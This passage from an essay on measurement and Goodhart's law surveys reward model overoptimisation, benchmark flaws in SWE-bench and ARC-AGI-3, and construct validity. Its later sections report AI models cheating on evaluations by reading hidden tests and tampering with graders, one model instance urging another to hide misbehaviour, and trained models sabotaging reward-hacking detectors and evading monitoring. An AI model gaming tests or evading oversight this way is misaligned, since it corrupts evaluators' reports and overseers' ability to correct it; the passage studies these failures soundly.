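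The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each possible answer x, let P(x) be the probability that the trained model gives it and Q(x) the probability that the reference copy does. The divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all answers, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the reference copy gives each of two answers half the time and training shifts this to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.37 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. This resembles Bridgman's advice to stay within the range already tried, applied here as a term in the training objective.

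Developers can also skip this training, have the model write n answers to each prompt, and keep the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-n sampling, and its KL divergence from sampling a single answer is log n − (n − 1)/n.

### Gold and proxy

Checking whether a rising score means better answers requires asking people again, and detecting small effects takes many comparisons. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores defined which answers were good. This model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers then used 90 per cent of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

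They then optimised answers against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model as well. The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, which Gao and colleagues called overoptimisation. They fitted these curves to the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

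Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one, and R is zero for the initial model's average answer. The coefficient α gives the early gain, and β gives the rate at which further optimisation reduces it. Both coefficients depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data.

This illustration uses best-of-n sampling with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score is in standard deviations.

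| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. Choosing from ten answers per prompt already gives most of the gain, and with 24 million the chosen answer is no better than the first one the model would have written. With reinforcement learning, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score would peak at 1.36, at d = 2.7.

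Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start of the curve, where its slope is infinite. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where the formula correctly predicted the results.

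Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A KL penalty did no more than stopping early, though the researchers suspected that this depended on their settings. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, although the researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster.

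Gao and colleagues included the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" among their test prompts. Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. As the researchers point out, results for single prompts are much more erratic than the average. Still, most people would say that the gold model got the riddle wrong. Within the experiment it cannot be wrong, because the researchers defined the true reward as its output. They adopted the strong claim deliberately, for convenience, and listed its drawbacks. Their experiment cannot detect the further overoptimisation that could result from a gap between what judges choose and what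 they actually want.

### Later experiments

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. This peak rose linearly with √log M. Because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M grows five-hundredfold, each further gain of the same size needs far more comparisons than the last.

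Their explanation treats optimisation as picking the best item from a sample. The best of m independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can support choosing the best of about 2M. A larger search would mean choosing between answers the data give no information about. In theory, then, the KL divergence should grow no faster than log M, which gives an estimate of how far the tried range extends.

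The experiment is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M 99.0 per cent, and with noisy labels log M fit very slightly better. For the larger proxies, √log M had a clearer advantage.

The theory also helps explain why the gold score falls. Aouad and colleagues' proofs use an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer gets only an average score if the comparisons provide no information about it. With such a proxy, the gold score levels off and never declines, so lack of data alone doesn't explain the fall in the experiments. The more likely cause is that real reward models give some answers high scores that the data do not justify. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had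 accidentally learned to score apologies highly.

Scores that do not come from a reward model show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a cheap language model marked answers against a checklist, with items such as "well-organized", and reinforcement learning raised the marks. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one that cost twenty times as much both marked answers to a separate set of test questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's marks peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell by a few points, while the cheap judge's climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's marks fell by 22 points. Leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the checklist at each step reduced that decline but did not prevent it.

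*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more severe case from legal reasoning. After training, a model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

An error in a reward model does damage only if it is larger for the answers that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are always wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n sampling does no harm however many samples are drawn. The paper also cites a classification by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall and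 then recover as optimisation increases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds overoptimisation across training methods, but its claim that strong optimisation systematically drives a model towards whatever the evaluator fails to see is too sweeping.

### The target plus an error

Mathematicians write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the target and X is the error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ² and τ² respectively. The aim is to find the average V among answers with score u.

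Take any number k and consider the quantity V − kU. Its covariance with U is σ² − k(σ² + τ²), which is zero when k = σ²/(σ² + τ²). For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. With this value of k, then, learning the score tells you nothing about V − kU, whose average stays at zero. The average of V must therefore be k times the score:

E[V | U = u] = u × σ²/(σ² + τ²).

If quality and error vary equally, k is one half, and answers scoring 3 have an average quality of 1.5. The score overstates their quality because some of them reached 3 by luck. But a higher score still means a better answer on average, however high the score. Gao and colleagues used this result to show that normal, independent error cannot fully explain their findings, since their gold scores fell.

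*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". Someone who knows k can correct the estimates by multiplying every score by it. This does not change the order of the answers, so the same answer is still chosen as the best.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If a score is the sum of quality and error, an answer of quality 0 needs an error above 10 to score above 10, while an answer of quality 2 needs an error above 8. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the better answer is about 80 million times as likely to score above 10, so such a score is excellent evidence of quality. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, the two chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in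 512, and the better answer is only about twice as likely to score above 10. It is only 6 per cent more likely to score above 100, so a score that high is evidence of a huge error and almost no evidence of quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several such cases. In one, the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, as in the example. As one selects answers with higher scores, the average target first rises, because moderately high scores mostly belong to good answers. Then it drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the average without selection.

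Once stricter selection starts to lower the average true value of the selected answers, score and true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Suppose the score is the true value V plus an error, and the errors follow a power law in which those above a large value x average 1.5x. We select only answers that score above 21. An answer with V = 1 then needs an error above 20, and such errors average 30, for an average score of 31. An answer with V = 0 needs an error above 21, and such errors average 31.5, for an average score of 31.5. So the worse answers that get in score slightly higher on average.

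The type of error in a proxy greatly affects how strongly one can select on it. Suppose the proxy and target have a correlation of 0.99 over all answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with normal errors, one could select the best answer in fifty billion before the proxy stopped being informative. With power-law errors and a bounded target, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent.

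They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user who grows attached to whatever he has already seen. The proxy underestimated the attachment but was otherwise correct, and its correlation with the target across 100,000 versions of the program was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the target, while the best version scored 56,539. They present this as a suggestive toy example, and the numbers depend on how they built the simulation.

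Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty does not solve the problem. If the errors again have tail 1/x³, a model could answer normally 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produce something that scores over a million. The KL divergence would be about 0.03 nats, less than a fifth of that from choosing the better of two answers. The model's average score would rise by at least 1,000, but its average quality would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

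To see whether this happens in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal, and a direct search for strange text with very high scores found little. A model that produced the highest-scoring text it found one time in a hundred would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore probably not what made the gold scores fall in experiments like Gao's. But light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality.

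If the error is not independent of the target, selecting for high scores can leave the target lower than it was before selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but has heavier tails where the target is lower. Extreme scores then come mostly from the worst answers, and as selection tightens, the average target falls without limit. A reward model that scores careful medical advice accurately but confident nonsense erratically would be a mild version of this.

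In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) sorted the possible outcomes into four types by what happens as the proxy rises towards its maximum.

| Form | Outcome for the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | The target has a heavier tail than the error |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, though its correlation with the proxy among top scorers fades to zero | Both are normal |
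| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed target, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | The largest errors go with the lowest targets |

The 2024 paper calls an effect strong when the correlation turns negative, so its power-law case counts as strong there but weak in this table.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's main addition is to let the error depend on the target. If both are normal and the target varies more than the error, the effect stays benign whatever their covariance. With variances of 2 and 1, the target rises on average by 0.67 for each point of the proxy when target and error are independent, 0.63 when their covariance is 0.5 and 0.75 when it is −0.5. In their example of the strong effect, large errors come with small targets, and the average target shrinks to zero as the proxy grows. It shrinks faster when the error has a lighter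 tail, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. They chose this dependence to keep the algebra tractable, so the example does not show how reward models behave, but it does show that knowing the tail of the error is not enough to predict the effect.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The same statistics can have several causes, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four, the first of which is the normal case derived above.

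- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for luck. A basketball team that recruits by height alone will miss better players who are shorter.
- Extremal: optimisation leaves the range in which proxy and target went together. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- Causal: raising the proxy does not raise the target, because something else linked them. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
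- Adversarial: somebody with other aims works on the proxy. Banks did so by inventing new kinds of deposit.

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves in these terms. They take α to reflect regressional effects, which slow the gain without reversing it, and attribute most of β to extremal ones. For example, a proxy trained only on answers where longer was better will go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. If this is right, the common practice of collecting fresh comparisons during training would correct the extremal errors but not the regressional ones. Under simplifying assumptions that Gao and colleagues did not test, splitting the optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score.

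They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their curves might stop holding once models could use such strategies. The runs in which o3 overwrote a grader's timer came three years later.

### Two procedures that part

Gao and colleagues could see the gold score fall only because they had a second procedure. Yang and colleagues likewise needed their expensive judge, and Koretz's team needed the district's old test. This suggests a description of Goodhart effects that Bridgman might have accepted, in which two procedures agree on ordinary answers, where they overlap, but disagree on answers selected for scoring high on one of them.

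One advantage of the description is that it does not mention V, so even people who doubt that there are true values can use it, and anyone with two measures can test it. It also implies a practical rule, which is to keep the second procedure out of the training. Finally, it explains why a constant error is harmless. Yang and colleagues made the same argument about their judges: a fixed bias would shift a judge's curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rose.

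This account doesn't identify which procedure went wrong. The two curves diverge in the same way whether the proxy has become too generous or the gold judge too strict. Gao and colleagues settled this by defining the gold judge as correct. Yang and colleagues could not, and they acknowledge that their stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed. So they examined which items the weaker judge had wrongly credited, and the answers themselves, which had become more and more like a template. This check relies on an idea of what makes a good answer that goes beyond either judge's scores, which the strong claim rules out.

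An optimiser tends to select answers because the reward model overrates them. Wedgwood's clay thermometer also disagreed with other thermometers, but nobody had chosen his kilns because the clay overstated their heat. Suppose two reward models agree on all but one answer in 10,000, which the first greatly overrates. They are interchangeable for almost any purpose, and Bridgman would have let them share a name. But if we sample 10,000 answers to each prompt and keep the one the first model scores highest, we will find an overrated answer for about 63 per cent of prompts, and whenever we find one, we will keep it. Agreement on typical answers is good evidence about typical answers, but a harder search finds less typical ones.

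Finally, two procedures can be wrong in the same way. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that was trained to grasp a ball using people's judgements of its attempts, but learned only to look as if it was grasping it. The reward model and the judges agreed, and would have disagreed only if the judges had seen the hand from another camera angle.

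## Software tasks scored by automatic tests

The people who judged the robot hand saw it from one camera angle, where a false grasp looked like a real one. Software seems to avoid this problem, because one program can check another. An engineer who repairs a fault usually writes automatic tests, short programs that run the repaired code and compare its output with the correct output. Anyone can rerun the tests and get the same result, so they come about as close as any working measurement to Bridgman's ideal of a definite procedure. Developers use such tests to score coding agents, AI models that read and edit files and run commands on their own.

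### Correct edits that fail

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark of tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, scored by automatic tests. For each task, the model gets a report of a fault and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The others passed before and should still pass. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* that if the tests that used to fail now pass, "this means the edit solves the issue".

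If OpenAI had meant this as a definition, it could never have found a test that rejected a correct edit, for the reason Gillies gave about measures that define their own concept. But it looked for such tests, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details that the description did not. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

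One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests loaded a new function by its name, which was not in the description, so a working solution that gave the function another name would fail. In another task, the original engineer had fixed three faults at once. The model was given a description of one fault but was tested on all three.

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9. But models did solve some of the flawed problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter with a particular name, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the project's release notes, where the name appears. All three models that OpenAI probed, including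 one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. When a test rejects correct work, the surest way to pass it is to recall the accepted answer, so the score increasingly measures what was in a model's training data.

### Incomplete edits that pass

OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that o3 often failed. Lenient tests mostly produce passes, so the audit was likely to find tests that were too strict but miss ones that were too lenient. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* was posted the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It describes an audit that avoided this bias by checking 100 randomly chosen tasks from the new benchmark. The most common flaw was tests that were too lenient, and in many cases they barely checked the feature the task asked for.

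*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and the researcher judged 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. This time the flaws included tests that let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named that as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

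Models' best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A score of 80.3 per cent is 587 tasks, but if 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the agents' count, about 30 of these could be tasks with lenient tests. The model passed at least 26 others (36 by the engineers' higher counts) despite tests that were too strict or descriptions that were vague or misleading. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have known. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

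Strict tests lower a model's score by rejecting good edits, and lenient tests raise it by accepting bad ones, but these errors cancel out only by luck. Suppose the tests reject a sixth of good edits and accept a quarter of bad ones. A model that really solves 60 per cent of tasks loses 10 points and gains 10, so its score is correct. A model that solves 30 per cent scores 42.5, and one that solves 90 per cent scores 77.5, so a real improvement of 60 points would appear as 35.

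Researchers cannot make a lasting correction for this, any more than for the Texas school tests, because the share of bad work that passes depends on what the model tries. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. It probably passed because the right outcome often left the booking records unchanged. An agent that searches for gaps in the tests will find more of them than one that does nothing.

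### Three time horizons for one model

METR's 50% time horizon shows how much the treatment of such gaps can matter. METR records how long skilled people take on each of more than 100 coding tasks and how often a model completes them. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not the time the model spends running.

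In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another task it accessed hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
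|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

Each treatment depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody tested, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model cheated as readily on tasks it could do as on tasks it could not. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. The remaining runs also included no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes measures only how often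 the grader returned a pass. It also puts the estimate far beyond the lengths at which METR trusts its tasks, so the estimate comes almost entirely from extending a curve.

The table poses no problem for a strict operationalist, because it describes three procedures and therefore three quantities. But METR also had to judge whether the model could automate AI research without people, so it turned to benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is close to METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR's approach is reasonable, but its evidence is less independent than Daniell's. Some of it came from OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post.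 METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What makes it cheating

METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using forbidden strategies, "rather than solving the task within the expected evaluation constraints". This definition depends on people's intentions as well as the score, because a bug is software behavior that the designers did not intend, and an expected constraint is one that somebody had in mind.

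An operationalist can answer by adding the rules to the procedure, so that a run succeeds if the tests pass and the agent did nothing on a list of forbidden actions. This is good practice, but no list covers every exploit. BlueDot Impact's speed task had such a rule, a limit on the weights, and a script that copied the reference weights would have obeyed it. When an agent does something new, a person has to decide whether it belongs on the list, and can do so only by asking what the task was for.

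An engineer who says "make the tests pass" may get code that handles only the tested cases, which is arguably what he asked for. METR believes that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a finding that the model's reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes, which suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. But the review also reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to them in their reasoning, and vague instructions can't explain those cases.

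Detecting cheating is itself a measurement, and it can also fail under pressure. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer of these faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which one instance of the model tried to get another to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean more honest models or better-hidden exploits, and outside testers who see only the finished model cannot tell which.

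### What else a model learns

Developers also use automatic tests as the reward in training. When a lenient test passes an exploit, training makes the model more likely to use that exploit again. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what else a model learns when training rewards exploits. They gave a model general knowledge of reward hacking, through documents or instructions, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could exploit.

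The model learned to exploit the tests. It also began doing things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with people who had harmful aims and pretending to share its developers' goals. When researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved in tests where it worked as an agent.

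The researchers then made one change to the training, telling the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still exploited them in over 99 per cent of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They suggested that a model trained on human writing has learned to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding a forbidden exploit strengthens that conduct too. On this explanation, an exploit that the instructions allow does not carry the same associations.

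Under the strong claim, the two kinds of training would be hard to tell apart, because the model passed the same tests in the same dishonest way. But the model had been told different things about the task, and this accounted for most of the difference in how it later behaved. Whether the instructions permit an exploit affects the model's later behavior, so "cheating" is more than a label that evaluators attach to a score they dislike.

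Permission is only a partial remedy. The model still exploits the tests, so its scores remain inflated and its code may not work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment unless something in the context triggers it. In a later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. It behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader, so testers who used only those would have thought it safe.

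### One set of puzzles, two scores

The same model can get very different scores even when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with people. A harness, the software that connects a model to the games, sends the model each new screen and controls how much of the past it can see. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives the model a best score of 62.7 per cent with one of two harnesses and 99.9 per cent with the other.

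| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with the most effort.

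In July, OpenAI objected to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every step. Changing these two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but its objection is fair, because the people who set the human standard could remember their earlier reasoning.

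ARC Prize uses one kind of harness to compare models under identical conditions and another to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. It now publishes both scores and labels each with its harness. Bridgman advised the same for lengths measured by touch and by light, and it works well as long as readers keep the labels, but many did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a score of 99.9 per cent spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it printed the comparison itself. On the Standard harness the two scores are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large gap.

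Human scores also need labels showing how they were measured. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, while OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public set. Both can be true because players lose points for using too many moves, and the average tester did not finish every game. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence with any harness, since the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

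### Do benchmarks measure what they are named for?

Checking whether a benchmark's test harness labels answers correctly is easier than checking whether the benchmark measures what its title names. Many benchmarks are presented as measures of "reasoning" or "safety", so researchers have to ask about their construct validity, which is whether they measure those concepts. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found patterns in the choice of concepts, tasks and scoring that undermine the claims people base on the results. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, which summarises the findings, more than half of the benchmarks used a disputed definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and slightly under half offered no evidence or argument that they measured it.

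*The Benchmark Trap* concludes that this makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a benchmark without a published validation may still be a good one. Binet's test predicted school performance before anyone had a theory of it. The paper argues more convincingly that better design alone will not solve the problem, because high scores bring developers customers and prestige. Campbell described similar pressure on police forces. The paper quotes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

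Another weakness of safety benchmarks is that they usually count failures without accounting for how often the situation arises or how much harm follows. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. One model refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm, which made up about 5 in 10,000 queries, and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which made up 593 in 10,000. The formula gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a much larger difference than the refusal rates suggest. (Two of the paper's four printed results, including the one for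 sexual content, do not match its formula.) The formula still does not measure how much harm each reply does.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends going back to Cronbach and Meehl's networks of relations. Borsboom's account is hard to apply because nobody yet knows whether a language model contains anything that should be called reasoning. Messick's account is little help in deciding what reasoning is.

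Freiesleben would have researchers draw up the network before they write any questions. They could start from a well-supported theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and correlates with working memory. They would then build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and compare many models. Reasoning scores should rise and fall with working memory scores and have little relation to emotional intelligence scores. If this pattern doesn't appear, either the benchmarks or the network must be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

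Borsboom objected that few terms in psychology can be precisely defined by their relations alone. Freiesleben replies that rich networks are hard to build for people, who tire of taking tests, whereas researchers can give one model hundreds of benchmarks. This gives researchers more data, but it may not give them the kind they need. Newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so nearly all benchmark scores will rise together across models. Researchers will therefore find it easy to show that two measures of reasoning agree, but hard to show that a measure of reasoning differs from a measure of anything else. The personality questionnaires failed to show such differences in models, where four of the five traits merged.

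Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, dispute the starting point. They compare giving a human psychological test to a language model to strapping a heart monitor to a robot arm. It may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose the questions in such tests because of how people answer them, and they model each answer as

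X = α + λξ + ε,

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, λ is how strongly the question responds to it, α is a constant and ε is noise. Scores from two groups are comparable only if α and λ are the same in both, and nobody can assume this for people and models.

Their example shows how easily a model can match human averages while ignoring the questions. On a common personality questionnaire, people average between 2.89 and 3.66 out of 5, depending on the trait. Half of the questions are scored in reverse, so a model that answers "strongly agree" to both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" scores 5 on the first and 1 on the second. Its average is 3, which is within the human range.

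Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may end up different from the human one, but he starts from the human theory because people who read that a model can "reason" will take the word in its human sense. Sühr and colleagues would rather work out which traits models have and then build tests for them. Their approach is safer for personality, where the human model of personality has already failed. For reasoning, the two approaches are more evenly matched, because a test for models that was unconnected to the human ability would need a different name.

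Much of this dispute does not arise for the claim that a model can fix bugs in Python projects. Engineers can read its edits, run the program and see whether the bug is gone, which is how OpenAI's reviewers could overrule the tests. The dispute matters when someone cites the same score as evidence that the model can reason.

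## Treating the measurement as evidence of the goal

Anyone who cites a score as evidence of reasoning assumes that reasoning affects the score in some regular way. Bunge (2010), in *Reading Measuring Instruments*, calls such an assumption an indicator hypothesis. He holds that every measuring instrument relies on an indicator, a functional relation between imperceptible facts and perceptible ones. For example, people infer the passing of time from the movement of a watch's hands. He complains that nearly all philosophers of science have overlooked indicators, perhaps because they are unfamiliar with laboratories.

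When a measurement is treated as evidence of a quantity, the assumed link between them is a hypothesis that could be false, rather than a definition. An aircraft's altimeter is a pressure gauge that converts pressure into height, on the assumption that pressure falls with height in a standard way. Near sea level, it converts each drop of one hectopascal, about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, into 27 feet of climb. If a plane flies into an area where the weather has lowered the pressure by 20 hectopascals, a pilot who holds the reading steady will descend about 540 feet without noticing. To avoid this, pilots ask a ground station for the local pressure and reset the altimeter. They can make this correction because they know how height and weather together produce the reading.

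Philosophers close to Bridgman had dropped complete definitions by the mid-1930s. According to Green, Rudolf Carnap replaced them with partial definitions because a scientific term may apply to infinitely many cases and no set of operations covers them all. Hempel later called this "openness of meaning". Without it, scientists could discover nothing about temperature that its definition didn't already contain.

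### Operationalism for the time being

The philosopher Elina Vessonen has recently defended a modest operationalism for psychology, using Carnap's later advice on forming concepts. She claims only that researchers can define some concepts by a test, and sometimes should. She imagines an early twentieth-century psychologist who has put together memory tasks, vocabulary questions and puzzles, but doesn't know whether people do well on them because of one mental ability, several, schooling or practice at tests. Vessonen would let the psychologist say that, for now, "intelligence" means what these tests test. The psychologist accepts that something real lies behind the scores but doesn't guess what it is.

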